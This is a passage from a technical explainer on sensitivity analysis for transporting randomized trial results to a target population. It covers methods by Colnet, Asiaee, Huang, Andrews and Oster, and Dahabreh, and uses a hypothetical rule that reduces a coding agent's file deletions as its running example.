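An average of 5 would require every smoker in the population to have the maximum score, so the lower row is more pessimistic than is plausible. Even in that row, the program reduces smoking. In the outcome model, the benefit would disappear only if the average score exceeded 7, which is impossible on a five-point scale. The weak point is β, because the researchers used data from the same 200 people both to find the modifiers and to estimate their strength, which tends to exaggerate it. In the weighted regression, β was 1.77 with a 95% interval from −1.77 to 5.30, so it could be positive or negative.

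The 2018 paper's example uses synthetic data modeled on a real trial of a newer HIV treatment. The outcome is the CD4 count, a measure of immune health, and the target is people diagnosed with HIV in the United States in 2006. The trial recorded severe immune suppression, which affected 45.6% of participants, but the target data did not. As the assumed share in the target rises from 20% to 60%, the estimated gain in CD4 count rises from 36.2 to 39.3 with the outcome model and falls from 38.4 to 37.5 with the weighted method. The estimates move in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether immune suppression makes the treatment more or less effective. This hardly matters here because both changes are much smaller than the sampling error, with confidence limits running from about 26 to 51.

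### Ratios and odds

A linear model may fit a yes-or-no outcome poorly because it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Nguyen and colleagues therefore extend both methods to models of log risks and log odds. The identity is unchanged on the log scale, so the error is still βΔ. On the original scale, the error multiplies the effect by exp(βΔ). For example, if β is 0.5 on the log-odds scale and Δ is 0.3, the correct odds ratio is the transported one times 1.16.

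The result is a geometric mean of individual odds ratios, which generally differs from the odds ratio for the whole population. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give a made-up example in which a drug's odds ratio is about 0.17 for women and for men, but 0.26 for the two groups combined. This happens even with sound randomization, because a population's odds ratio, unlike its risk difference, isn't an average of the values for its parts. Developers therefore can't tell from an average odds ratio how many deletions the rule prevents. The 2018 paper left the combination of a nonlinear model and a risk difference to later work.

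### Modifiers missing from the trial, the target or both

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022), in *Causal effect on a target population*, extend the identity to other patterns of missing data. They assume that the treatment effect is linear in the covariates, but let the untreated outcome depend on them in any way. The quantities the analyst has to guess depend on where the modifier is missing.

| Modifier missing from | What the data provide | What the analyst must supply | Assumption about covariates |
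|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Its strength | Its mean in the target | None |
| Trial only | Its mean in the target and its relation to other covariates there | Its strength and its mean in the trial | Covariates are normally distributed and related in the same way in both populations |
| Both | Nothing | Its strength and the imbalance | It is independent of the measured covariates |

When the modifier is missing from the trial, adjusting for measured covariates that correlate with it may already have removed part of the imbalance. Adjusting for such a covariate therefore reduces the error, even if the covariate does not influence the treatment effect itself.

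*Accounting for Missing Covariates in Heterogeneous Treatment Estimation* (2024) also bounds effects when modifiers are missing from the trial, and it doesn't need a linear model. But it assumes that, among units with the same measured covariates, the missing modifier has the same distribution in the trial and the target. This makes the imbalance zero, so the bounds apply to effects in finer subgroups and don't account for bias in the average effect from a hidden difference between the two populations.

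Colnet and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, linearly imputing the missing modifier, meaning predicting it from the measured covariates, leaves the same error as ignoring it. In the coding agent example, 10% of trial tasks at every length had deadlines, so a model fitted to the trial would predict deadlines for 10% of deployment tasks too, and the estimate would again be −0.114. The error comes from the part of the modifier that the measured covariates can't predict, and the imputed values add no information about that part.

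A proxy can help if it is recorded in both populations. Colnet and colleagues' example is using children's height in place of their age. They treat the proxy as the modifier plus random noise and assume that the modifier is independent of the measured covariates, with the same variance in trial and target. Replacing the modifier with the proxy then leaves an error of

βΔ · (noise variance) / (modifier variance + noise variance)

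If the proxy's noise has a quarter of the modifier's variance, a fifth of the error remains. If the two variances are equal, half of it remains. A very noisy proxy is hardly better than none. If one of the datasets records both the proxy and the modifier, an analyst can estimate the noise in that dataset.

### Class sizes in Tennessee

Colnet and colleagues tested their methods on data from the Tennessee STAR experiment, which began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. Among 4,218 children, small classes raised average grades by 12.80 points, which the researchers treated as the true effect. They set aside 500 children as the target population and drew a deliberately unrepresentative trial of 563 from the rest, in which selection depended on the school's type of neighborhood.

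In this trial the effect was only 4.85 points. Transporting it with all the covariates gave 13.05, close to the truth, but leaving out the neighborhood variable gave 5.87. The researchers then treated that variable as missing from the target and let its mean range from 2.1 to 2.7, which produced effects from 9.5 to 16.7. When they treated it as missing from the trial instead, they estimated its strength using imputation and supplied the true imbalance. The estimated error was −6.4 points, close to the true error of −7.08, even though a statistical test had rejected the assumption that the covariates were related in the same way in both populations.

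These results show that the formula works on data from real pupils, but the researchers already knew the true values. They chose a range that contained the true mean in one test and used the true imbalance in the other. An analyst without that knowledge could have chosen a range that excluded the true value.

### A head-injury drug in France

In Colnet and colleagues' other application, the true effect in the target population is unknown. The CRASH-3 trial tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, on patients with brain injuries at 175 hospitals in 29 countries. The drug lowered the average score on a 30-point disability scale by an estimated 0.29 points, with a 95% interval from 0.80 lower to 0.21 higher. For patients in a registry of French trauma centers, the transported estimate was 0.08 points lower, with an interval from 0.50 lower to 0.44 higher.

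That estimate leaves out the time between injury and treatment. Earlier research had found that the drug loses 10% of its effectiveness with every 20 minutes of delay. The researchers treated this modifier as missing from both datasets, so they took its strength from the earlier research and, for its imbalance, assumed that French patients got the drug 10 to 30 minutes earlier than trial patients. Under these assumptions, omitting time to treatment caused almost ten times as much error as omitting the patients' level of consciousness would have. Correcting for it suggested that the drug has a clear benefit in France.

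This conclusion depends heavily on how one converts a 10% loss of effectiveness into points on the disability scale. A tenth of the trial's effect is only 0.03 points, but the estimate would have to move by more than 0.44 points for its interval to exclude zero.

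## When the modifier was never measured

Suppose the developers of the coding agent didn't record deadlines in either the trial or deployment, or suspect they are missing a modifier they can't name. The error of the transported effect is still βΔ, moderation strength times imbalance, but now they have no data on either factor.

Analysts can still put limits on β and Δ. Asiaee and colleagues' paper on omitted variables shows that if β and Δ each stay within their limit in every covariate group, the error is at most the product of the two limits. With limits of 0.20 and 0.30, the rule's effect in deployment would lie within 0.06 of −0.114, in [−0.174, −0.054].

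This works when somebody can name the modifier. Otherwise a limit on β means little, because β is the change in the effect per unit of the modifier and nobody knows what the unit is. Even with a named modifier, β and Δ depend on the choice of unit. Measuring the time to a deadline in minutes instead of hours divides β by 60 and multiplies Δ by 60. Their product stays the same, but a limit of 0.20 on β now allows a modifier 60 times as strong. Several researchers have therefore replaced β and Δ with shares, correlations or ratios, which have no units.

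### Strength and imbalance as shares of variance

R² is the share of a variable's variance that other variables explain. A partial R² is the share of the remaining variance that one more variable explains. Asiaee and colleagues use two partial R² values.

The partial R² for effects, R²_τ, describes the unseen modifier's strength. Tasks of the same length differ in how much the rule helps, and R²_τ is the share of that variation that the modifier explains. The partial R² for selection, R²_S, describes the modifier's imbalance between the trial and deployment. In the pooled tasks from both populations, task length partly predicts S, the population a task came from, because most long tasks come from deployment. R²_S is the share of the remaining variation in S that the modifier explains.

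The bound is

|target effect − transported effect| ≤ σ · √(R²_τ · R²_S / v)

where σ² is the variance of the treatment effect that the measured covariates leave unexplained, and v is the variance of S that they leave unexplained.

We can derive it by measuring the modifier in standard deviations. The slope of a regression line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so β has size σ√R²_τ. Regressing the modifier on S gives the difference between the populations, Δ, which has size √(R²_S / v). Multiplying the two sizes gives the right-hand side.

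If the developers pool equal numbers of trial and deployment tasks, the variance of S is 0.25. Task length explains a sixth of it, so v is about 0.208. For σ², Asiaee and colleagues suggest an upper limit, the sum of the outcome variances in the two arms among units with the same covariates. Here that comes to 0.212. For the error to reach 0.114 and cancel the rule's effect, the product R²_τ · R²_S has to be at least

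v · (0.114 / σ)² ≈ 0.013

Asiaee and colleagues call this tipping point, measured in explained variance, the robustness value. A modifier that explained equal shares of the effect variation and the selection variation would have to explain about 11% of each to cancel the effect. Unequal shares could also cancel it, but not if either share were below 1.3%.

In the earlier example, deadlines with a β of 0.20 canceled the effect when 67% of deployment tasks had one, compared with 10% of trial tasks. On this scale, such deadlines would explain about 4% of the effect variation and 30% of the selection variation, and the product is again 0.013.

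Eleven percent is a higher threshold than it sounds. A modifier with 11% of each would have to change the effect by about 0.15 per standard deviation, and its mean would have to differ between trial and deployment by about 0.74 standard deviations, which is a large difference for two sets of tasks of the same length.

The percentage also depends on how many target units the analyst pools. Suppose the developers add all their logs, giving 198,000 deployment tasks and 2,000 trial tasks. The robustness value falls from 0.013 to 0.0005, and the equal shares fall from 11% to about 2%, although nothing about the rule or the tasks has changed. When only one task in a hundred comes from the trial, even a large difference between the populations explains little of the variance in S. The same deadlines would now explain 1.4% of it instead of 30%. An analyst can therefore compare a robustness value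 with measured covariates in the same pooled data, but not with another study's robustness value or a fixed standard such as 10%.

### When strength or imbalance varies between groups

The formula needs the linear model from the case of a known modifier, including a β that is the same in every covariate group. Δ must also be the same in every group, so if deadlines are 30 percentage points more common in deployment among short tasks, they must be 30 points more common among long tasks too.

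Constant imbalance matters because R²_S and the error weight the covariate groups differently. R²_S gives more weight to groups in which trial and target units are evenly mixed, whereas the error weights each group by its share of the target population. In the developers' pooled data, which has equal numbers of trial and target units, long tasks get 36% of the weight in R²_S but make up 60% of deployment.

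In the earlier scenario, somebody always answers the agent's questions in the trial but nobody answers them on long deployment tasks. The rule has no effect on those tasks, so β is 0.15, and the imbalance is 1 for long tasks and 0 for short ones. The true error is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, which leaves an effect of −0.024. The formula would give an imbalance of 0.36 instead of 0.6, and therefore an error of 0.054. Even if the developers had guessed both shares and σ correctly, their interval would stop at −0.060 and miss the true effect.

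Asiaee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that the limits on β and Δ themselves remain valid. With limits of 0.15 and 1, the interval is [−0.264, 0.036], which contains both the true effect and zero.

### The variation in individual effects

Even a randomized trial can't determine σ², because nobody observes individual effects. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) points out that a treatment with a good average effect may still harm many people if individual effects vary widely.

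The trial shows how outcomes vary with the rule (V₁) and without it (V₀), but not how the two outcomes go together on the same task. The variance of the individual effects is

V₁ + V₀ − 2 · covariance of the two potential outcomes

so the sum of the arms' variances is an upper limit only if the covariance isn't negative. Asiaee and colleagues list the sum as an upper bound without this condition. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) gives it as a limit only for nonnegative correlation, although its authors consider a negative correlation unlikely after adjustment for covariates.

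A negative correlation would mean that the agent tends to delete files under the rule on the tasks where it would otherwise have left them alone. Tight deadlines could have this effect. Without any assumption about the correlation, the variance can be as large as the square of the sum of the two standard deviations, (√V₁ + √V₀)².

For a yes-or-no outcome that limit is too generous. Deletions are uncommon in both arms, so on most tasks the agent deletes nothing with or without the rule, and the two outcomes can't be perfect opposites. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* derives sharp limits by pairing the outcomes in the two arms by rank, in the same order for the smallest variance and in opposite orders for the largest. The choice of limit changes the developers' result:

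| Assumption about the two potential outcomes | Largest σ² | Equal shares that would cancel the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The rule never causes a deletion | 0.085 | 18% |
| They are not negatively correlated | 0.212 | 11% |
| None, using the sharp limit for yes-or-no outcomes | 0.253 | 10% |
| None, using the squared sum of standard deviations | 0.413 | 8% |

An analyst can also choose a value between the extremes. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* proposes a rank correlation between the outcomes with and without treatment, much like the one in Gechter's method. As the correlation rises from 0 to 1, the variance falls linearly from V₁ + V₀ to its smallest possible value. But the data contain no information about this correlation, so the developers would have to make a third guess on top of the two they already have.

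All of these limits come from trial tasks, but the bound needs the variance across trial and deployment together. If the unmeasured modifier makes the rule's effects vary more in deployment, the trial's estimate of σ² is too low. An individual effect on a yes-or-no outcome can only be −1, 0 or 1, so its variance can't exceed 1. If σ² is 1, equal shares of about 5% would cancel the effect. Of these figures, only the 5% needs no assumption about outcomes in deployment.

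### What the simulations tested

Asiaee and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data with 2,000 trial units, 5,000 target units and five measured covariates. A hidden modifier had a strength of 0.5 and an average imbalance of 0.25, so the transported effect was off by 0.125. They fixed the imbalance at its true average and varied the assumed limit on its strength.

The interval never contained the true effect when the limit was below 0.5 and always did when the limit was 0.5 or higher. Such an abrupt change suggests that the calculation left out sampling error. With sampling error, an interval exactly as wide as the bias should miss the true effect about half the time.

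The researchers then added a 95% sampling interval, and coverage was 100% even with an assumed strength of zero. They explain that sampling uncertainty alone spans the true effect when the estimate is unbiased on average. That explanation doesn't fit their design, because they built in a bias of 0.125.

These tests also provide little evidence about the partial R² bound. They used limits on β and Δ directly, and the imbalance in the simulated data changed with a covariate, which violates the constant-imbalance assumption. An analyst who has never seen data on the modifier won't know its true average imbalance either.

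In another simulation, the strength varied with a covariate and the untreated outcome followed a curve. Coverage rose with the assumed strength but was still below 95% at the highest value tested. The paper's abstract, however, describes the bounds as conservative when the model is wrong. A simulation with 50 covariates, of which 10 mattered, showed that the bounds allow for a missing modifier but don't correct a badly fitting outcome model.

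### Errors in the weights

Analysts who transport an effect by reweighting can describe the problem without a linear model. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) compares the weights the analyst used with the ideal weights that would also have balanced the missing modifier.

In the coding agent's trial, each short task has a weight of 0.5 and each long task a weight of 3. Suppose again that 67% of deployment tasks have deadlines. The ideal weight of a long task would then be about 20 with a deadline and 1.1 without one, so the weight of 3 is far too small for long tasks with deadlines and too large for the other long tasks.

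The bias is the covariance between these errors in the weights and the individual effects. If the errors are large but unrelated to how much the rule helps, they cancel out. Huang writes the bias as

ρ · √(var(w) · R²_w / (1 − R²_w) · σ²_τ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the weight errors and the individual effects in the trial, var(w) is the variance of the analyst's weights, and σ²_τ is the variance of the individual effects. R²_w is the share of the ideal weights' variance that comes from the errors. The formula follows because the errors are uncorrelated with the analyst's weights, so the variance of the ideal weights is the variance of the analyst's weights plus the variance of the errors.

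Huang's robustness value is the shared value of R²_w and ρ² at which the bias cancels the estimate. For the coding agent, var(w) is 1 and the sharp limit on σ²_τ in the trial is 0.196, so the robustness value is about 23%.

The 23% looks safer than the 10% or 11% from the partial R² bound, but the percentages measure different things. Under both approaches, deadlines on 67% of deployment tasks cancel the effect. In Huang's terms, those deadlines account for 88% of the variance in the ideal weights, with a correlation of about 0.10 in absolute value, or 1% of the variation in effects. Someone who looked only at the 23% might not expect so weak a correlation to cancel the effect.

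Huang stresses that every parameter is bounded. R²_w lies between 0 and 1, and ρ can't exceed √(1 − c²) in absolute value, where c is the correlation between the analyst's weights and the individual effects. If the measured covariates explain most of the variation in effects, an omitted one can't explain much more. These bounds rarely help in practice. For the coding agent, c is about −0.08, so ρ can be anything between −0.997 and 0.997.

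Bounded parameters don't guarantee a useful bound on the bias. In Huang's extreme-scenario analysis, both ρ² and R²_w equal 1 − c², which makes the ideal weights perfectly correlated with the individual effects. For the coding agent this gives a bias of 5.4, although no effect on the outcome can be larger than 1. The worst-case interval [−1, 1] is much narrower and needs no model of the weights. The formula allows even larger biases than the extreme scenario, since the bias grows without limit as R²_w approaches 1. Huang calls the scenario extremely conservative and suggests assuming that the ideal weights explain less of the variation in effects.

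The published version, *Sensitivity analysis for the generalization of experimental results* (Huang, 2024), has two sensitivity parameters instead of three. Huang combines the third, the variance of the individual effects (σ²_τ), with var(w) into a scaling factor, which the analyst bounds from the data. The mathematics is the same, but the analyst now varies only R²_w and ρ and can more easily overlook the uncertainty about σ²_τ. The published version also moves the extreme scenario to an appendix and adds a way to recalculate confidence intervals for each pair of parameter values.

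The preprint's formula for the limit on σ²_τ mistakenly omits the squares, which reduces both the upper and lower limits to the average effect. Huang's R package, senseweight, has been available from CRAN (2025) since August 2025.

The method also works for estimates that combine weighting with an outcome model. The formula then replaces the individual effects with the part of them that the outcome model fails to predict, so a good model makes the estimate less vulnerable to bias. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) develops a nonparametric analysis for several studies at once, because most earlier methods handle only a single trial.

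Huang's approach requires overlap for the unmeasured modifier as well as the measured covariates, so it can't handle a trial where somebody was always there to answer questions. The developers would need to work with β and Δ, or use worst-case bounds for the deployment tasks where nobody is there.

### Extrapolating from measured selection

Adjusting for measured covariates changes the estimate, and the size of that change may hint at how much the unmeasured ones matter. Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, turn this idea into a formula for trials whose participants are part of the target population. If selection into the trial is weak,

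trial effect − target effect ≈ Ψ · (trial effect − transported effect)

The difference in brackets is the bias from measured covariates, which the analyst can estimate. The selection ratio Ψ scales it up or down to the total bias:

Ψ = 1 + (covariance of individual effects with unmeasured drivers of selection) / (covariance of individual effects with measured drivers of selection)

Ψ is 1, and the transported effect is approximately right, if the unmeasured variables don't influence the effect, don't influence selection, or influence the two in unrelated ways. If measured and unmeasured variables influence selection in the same proportions as they influence the effect, Ψ is at least 1, and adjusting for the measured ones removes only part of the bias. Ψ then equals the R² for individual effects using all the variables, divided by the R² using only the measured ones. The unidentified variance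 of the individual effects cancels out of this ratio, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it.

Andrews and Oster apply the approximation to an experiment at a Chinese call center. About half of the workers volunteered to work from home, and the experimenters randomized among eligible volunteers. Working from home raised a measure of job performance by 0.271. The volunteers had longer commutes and were more likely to have children. Adjusting for these and similar differences gives an estimate of 0.289 for all eligible workers. With Ψ between 1 and 2, the effect lies between 0.289 and 0.309. For the effect to be zero, Ψ would have to be −14.7, so the unmeasured bias would have to be much larger than the measured bias and in the opposite direction.

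The same calculation is easy for the coding agent, although its trial tasks aren't part of deployment. Adjusting for task length moves the effect from −0.078 to −0.114, so the measured bias is 0.036. As Ψ increases from 1 to 2, the target effect moves from −0.114 to −0.150. The target effect is zero when Ψ is about −2.2.

The interval [−0.150, −0.114] lies entirely on the favorable side of the transported effect. If the developers set Ψ to at least 1, they would be assuming that unmeasured differences, like task length, make the rule look worse in the trial than it is in deployment. Deadlines make it look better in the trial. If 40% of deployment tasks had deadlines, the effect would be −0.054 and Ψ would be about −0.7. The developers need a reason to expect unmeasured differences to act in the same direction as task length, and the direction for task length is itself only a weak reason.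 Selection also isn't weak here, since long tasks are three times as common in deployment as in the trial.

The Ψ that would cancel the effect is also flawed because irrelevant covariates make the result look more robust. Suppose the developers had recorded only the programming language of each task, and adjusting for it moved the estimate from −0.078 to −0.079. Ψ would then have to be −78 to cancel the effect, and the result would look extremely robust because the developers had measured nothing relevant.

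The −14.7 from the call center is open to the same doubt, since the adjustment moved that estimate by only 0.018. Andrews and Oster respond that commute time and children probably matter in the decision to work from home. That is a reason to think these covariates matter for selection, but they also have to predict how much a worker gains from working at home.

### What the analyst has to guess

| Approach | What the analyst guesses | Main assumptions | Violation that cancels the coding agent's effect |
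|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on β and Δ | Strength and imbalance in the modifier's own units | Effect is linear in the modifier | β times Δ of 0.114 |
| Asiaee and colleagues | Shares of effect variation and selection variation, plus a limit on σ² | Linear effect, constant strength and constant imbalance | 11% of each, with equal sample sizes |
| Huang | Share of ideal-weight variation and its correlation with effects, plus a limit on σ²_τ | Overlap for the unseen modifier | 23% of each |
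| Andrews and Oster | Ratio of total bias to measured bias | Weak selection and a relevant set of measured covariates | Ratio of −2.2 |

Every row of the last column describes the same −0.114 and the same trial, but the result could seem fragile or solid to a reader depending on the row. None of the figures gives the probability that such a modifier exists.

Huang's formula needs the fewest assumptions about how the modifier works, but its parameters are the hardest to picture. Few people have a sense of how strongly errors in the weights correlate with effects that nobody can observe. The partial R² values are a little easier to think about, and they are mainly useful for comparison with measured covariates. Andrews and Oster's method needs only one number, but the number's sign matters more than its size, and the measured covariates may be a poor guide to it.

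β and Δ are the better choice when the developers suspect a particular unmeasured modifier, such as whether anyone is around to answer the agent's questions. A customer can estimate how often somebody is at the keyboard during a long task, but not what share of residual selection variance their presence explains.

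## Limiting how far outcomes may differ between trial and target

An analyst who can't describe the unseen modifier can instead assume a limit on the difference in outcomes it would cause. For the coding agent, this is a limit on how far deletion rates may differ between trial and deployment among tasks of the same length. This limit covers all the modifiers together. It also covers altered versions of the treatment and interference between agents, which the formulas with β and Δ can't represent.

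### Subtracting an assumed gap in mean outcomes

The simplest approach is to guess the gap and subtract it. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, define a bias function for each treatment a:

u(a, x) = E[Y(a) | X = x, S = 1] − E[Y(a) | X = x, S = 0]

This is the trial's mean outcome minus the target's, among units with the same covariates. The mean outcome in the target is therefore the transported mean minus the average of u over the target's covariate mix. Doing this for both arms and subtracting gives

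target effect = transported effect − average of δ(x), with δ(x) = u(1, x) − u(0, x)

δ is the treatment effect in the trial minus the effect in the target, within the same covariate group. If outcomes in the trial and target differ by the same amount in both arms, the effect is the same and δ is zero. If a single linear effect modifier accounts for the difference in effects, the average of δ is −βΔ.

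If nobody answers the agent's questions on long deployment tasks, the deletion rate on those tasks with the rule is 30% instead of 15%. So u is −0.15 for long tasks with the rule and zero otherwise. The average of δ is 0.6 × (−0.15) = −0.09, and the effect in deployment is −0.114 + 0.09 = −0.024, as before. For this calculation, the developers have to guess how many more deletions to expect, but they don't have to explain the increase.

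Bounded variation, one of the assumptions that narrow worst-case bounds, limits the size of u, and the analyst reports the whole range of effects that this limit allows. Dahabreh and colleagues instead recalculate the effect at each value of u on a grid. This needs no special software, because the analyst can subtract u from each trial outcome and run the usual weighted regression.

They tried this on a trial of peginterferon, a drug for chronic hepatitis C, in patients who had not responded to earlier treatment. The researchers picked two of the trial's ten centers because their results differed, used one as the trial and the other as the target, and compared their prediction with the target center's randomized results. The outcome was the platelet count, which the drug lowers, measured in thousands after nine months.

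| | Change in platelet count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First center, adjusted for covariates | −36.4 | −55.6 to −17.1 |
| Transported to the second center | −49.7 | −67.4 to −32.0 |
| Second center's own trial, unadjusted | −84.9 | −116.5 to −53.4 |
| Second center's own trial, adjusted | −62.1 | −85.2 to −39.0 |

The adjusted figure, −62.1, is the better benchmark because the second center had only 92 patients in the analysis, and by chance its untreated patients started with higher platelet counts than its treated ones, which exaggerated the drug's effect. The transported estimate differs from the adjusted figure by about 12, well within sampling error.

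Dahabreh and colleagues let δ range from −60 to 60, based on the spread across all ten centers, where mean platelet counts differed by up to about 40 among treated patients and 56 among untreated ones. The effect at the second center then lies between about −110 and 10, a range that contains both of that center's own estimates. They write that δ would have to be below −25 or −30 to reverse the sign of the effect. By their formula, the sign changes when δ equals the transported effect, which is about −50, so the result is nearly twice as robust as they report.

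Subtraction works less well for yes-or-no outcomes because it can produce impossible rates. The rate of deletions on short tasks with the rule is 4%, so a u of 5 percentage points would imply −1% in deployment. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend the method mainly for outcomes without a floor or ceiling. Researchers have since applied bias functions to other problems, such as deciding whether to provisionally approve a vaccine before a trial has measured enough cases of disease. *A surrogate endpoint-based provisional approval causal roadmap, illustrated by vaccine development* uses them for this because even a trial that recorded the disease would estimate the biases very imprecisely.

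### Tilting the outcome distribution

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, solve the problem of impossible rates by changing the probabilities of outcomes instead of their mean. They assume that

f(y | a, x, S = 0) ∝ exp(η·q(y)) · f(y | a, x, S = 1)

where f is the probability or density of outcome y, q is an increasing function that the analyst chooses, and η is a sensitivity parameter that can differ between the arms. The symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities sum to one. If η is zero, the transport assumption holds. If it is positive, high outcomes are more common in the target than in the trial.

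For a yes-or-no outcome with q(y) = y, the tilt turns a trial probability p into

exp(η)·p / (exp(η)·p + 1 − p)

Adding η to the log odds of the outcome multiplies the odds by exp(η) and keeps the probability between 0 and 1. For the coding agent, the rule has no effect in deployment if moving from the trial to deployment multiplies the odds of a deletion by about 1.57 with the rule (η ≈ 0.45) and divides them by about 1.57 without it (η ≈ −0.45).

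By Bayes' theorem, the same number also describes how tasks get into the trial. Suppose two tasks have the same length, and the agent would delete a file despite the rule on the first but not on the second. If η is 0.45, the odds that the first task comes from deployment rather than the trial are 1.57 times the odds for the second. Some people may find this easier to judge than a change in deletion rates.

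Dahabreh and colleagues applied the tilt to the trial of coronary surgery, where most eligible patients had declined randomization. Complete records were available for 733 randomized patients and 955 who declined. The researchers gave the two arms opposite values of η and increased its size from 0 to 1, so the odds of death within ten years rose by a factor of up to 2.7 under one treatment and fell by the same factor under the other. The results changed more for the patients who declined than for all eligible patients together, because 43% of that combined group were in the trial and their outcomes don't depend on η.

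The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't give a tipping point, but a rough calculation suggests it is very low. Surgery's transported benefit for the patients who declined was only 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points. If about a fifth of them would die within ten years under either treatment, an η of about 0.05 would cancel that benefit.

A tilt changes the outcomes according to a particular formula, so the analyst gets one effect for each pair of values of η, not a bound on the effects that other kinds of change could produce. Other formulas have been proposed, including one by Andridge, Song and West (2025) in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model for Generalization*. They combine the baseline covariates into a proxy and vary two bounded parameters. Their method needs only summary data on the target's covariates.

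### A limit on every outcome's probability

In their paper on sharp bounds, Asiaee and colleagues allow any change in the outcome distribution, up to a limit. The outcome-shift limit Λ is the largest factor by which the probability of any outcome may differ between trial and target, given treatment and covariates:

1/Λ ≤ f(y | a, x, S = 0) / f(y | a, x, S = 1) ≤ Λ

A Λ of 1 restores the transport assumption. With a Λ of 2, every outcome is at most twice and at least half as likely in the target as in the trial. As Λ grows without limit, the interval approaches the worst-case bounds, except when an outcome never occurred in the trial, as can happen with rare outcomes. If the agent never deleted a file on some kind of task in the trial, then under the model it never will in deployment, because any multiple of zero is zero.

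The next step is to find the highest mean outcome that Λ allows. Suppose a repair takes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 hours in the trial, all equally likely, so the mean is 3.5 hours. If Λ is 2, the worst case doubles the probability of the two longest times, from 1/6 to 1/3 each, and halves the probability of each of the other four. The probabilities still sum to one, and the mean rises to 4.5 hours.

In the worst case, which has the highest mean allowed, probabilities are multiplied by Λ above a single threshold and divided by Λ below it. If a distribution instead raised the probability of a short time and lowered that of a longer one, moving some probability from the short time to the longer one would increase the mean. Because the probabilities must sum to one, outcomes above the threshold make up a share 1/(Λ + 1) of the trial distribution. To find the lowest mean, the analyst multiplies the probabilities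 of the shortest times by Λ and divides the rest by Λ.

For a yes-or-no outcome with trial probability p, the threshold rule gives a highest possible probability of

min(Λp, 1 − (1 − p)/Λ)

The second term applies when p is above 1/(Λ + 1). It keeps the probability of a "no" from falling by more than a factor of Λ.

Asiaee and colleagues calculate the bounds by sorting. Within each arm, the analyst weights the trial units to match the target's covariate mix, sorts them by outcome and divides every weight by Λ. This leaves a share 1 − 1/Λ of the total weight to redistribute. To get the highest mean, the analyst starts with the highest outcome and raises each unit's weight to Λ times its original value until no weight is left. Starting with the lowest outcome gives the lowest mean. The lower bound on the effect is the lowest treated mean minus the highest untreated mean, and the upper bound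 is the highest treated mean minus the lowest untreated mean.

With the rule, 10.6% of the reweighted trial tasks end in a deletion. At a Λ of 1.5, dividing every task's weight by 1.5 reduces this to 7.1% and frees a third of the total weight. Raising the tasks with deletions to their limit uses 8.8 percentage points of the freed weight and brings the rate to 15.9%, and the rest goes back to tasks without deletions. The deletion rate is between 7.1% and 15.9% with the rule, and the same steps give 14.7% to 33% without it. The effect of the rule in deployment therefore lies in [−0.259, 0.012].

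The tipping point is the Λ at which the highest rate with the rule equals the lowest rate without it. Solving 0.106Λ = 0.22/Λ gives about 1.44. If we know from logs that 22% of deployment tasks end in a deletion without the rule, only the rate with the rule can vary, and the tipping point rises to 0.22/0.106, or about 2.08.

### When the two arms move in opposite directions

At a Λ of 1.5, the upper end of the interval corresponds to a strange deployment in which, compared with trial tasks of the same length, the agent deletes files 50% more often with the rule and a third less often without it. The effect can change sign only because the deletion rates in the two arms move in opposite directions.

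Many plausible differences would move both arms in the same direction. If deployment involves messier folders, the agent might delete more files with or without the rule. If the same factor c multiplies both rates, the effect is −0.114c, which is negative for every positive c. It stays negative even if c differs between short and long tasks, because the rule reduces deletions on both.

| Λ | Both rates can vary separately | Rate without the rule known to be 22% | One factor multiplies both rates |
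|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | [−0.176, −0.056] | [−0.132, −0.093] | [−0.137, −0.095] |
| 1.5 | [−0.259, 0.012] | [−0.149, −0.061] | [−0.171, −0.076] |
| 2 | [−0.387, 0.102] | [−0.167, −0.008] | [−0.228, −0.057] |

The tipping points of 1.44 and 2.08 describe the same requirement. The rule loses its benefit if the ratio of the deletion rate with the rule to the rate without it rises by a factor of 2.08. If both rates can vary, each has to change by a factor of 1.44, in opposite directions, because 1.44 squared is about 2.08. If one rate is fixed, the other has to change by the full 2.08. A reader who sees only "1.44" might therefore think the result is more fragile than it is.

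As long as the outcome is uncommon in both arms, the tipping point also does not depend on how common it is. A rule that cut deletions from 0.22% to 0.106% would have the same tipping point of 1.44, although at any given Λ the interval for its effect would be a hundred times narrower.

The rates with and without the rule can still move in opposite directions. In the scenario where the agent's questions go unanswered, the deletion rate on long tasks doubles with the rule and doesn't change without it, which requires a Λ of 2. But the interval already contains the scenario's effect of −0.024 at Λ = 1.33, because the worst case also lowers the rate without the rule.

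### What the simulations show

Asiaee and colleagues test their bounds on simulated trials of 500 units with a hidden modifier that is more common in the target. The true effect is 2.25, and the transported effect is 0.25 too low. Coverage is the share of runs in which an interval contains the true effect.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap, assuming transport | about 70% | 0.80 |
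| Λ = 1.2 | 69% | 0.74 |
| Λ = 1.4 | 98% | 1.36 |
| Λ = 2 | 100% | 2.76 |
| Worst case | 100% | 14.6 |

A bootstrap interval measures only sampling error, because it comes from drawing many new samples from the data and recalculating the estimate each time. The comparison used 500 runs according to the main text, but 50 according to the appendix. In a separate experiment, the bootstrap's coverage fell from about 50% with 200 trial units to below 10% with 5,000, as the interval narrowed around the wrong value.

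The 100% coverage at a Λ of 2 is less impressive than it looks, because the interval extends about 1.4 on either side of an estimate whose bias is only 0.25. A Λ of 1.4 already gives 98% coverage at half the width. Asiaee and colleagues report coverage near zero at a Λ of 1 and attribute it to the failed transport assumption. But the interval at that value is a single number, which would almost never equal the true effect even if the assumption held.

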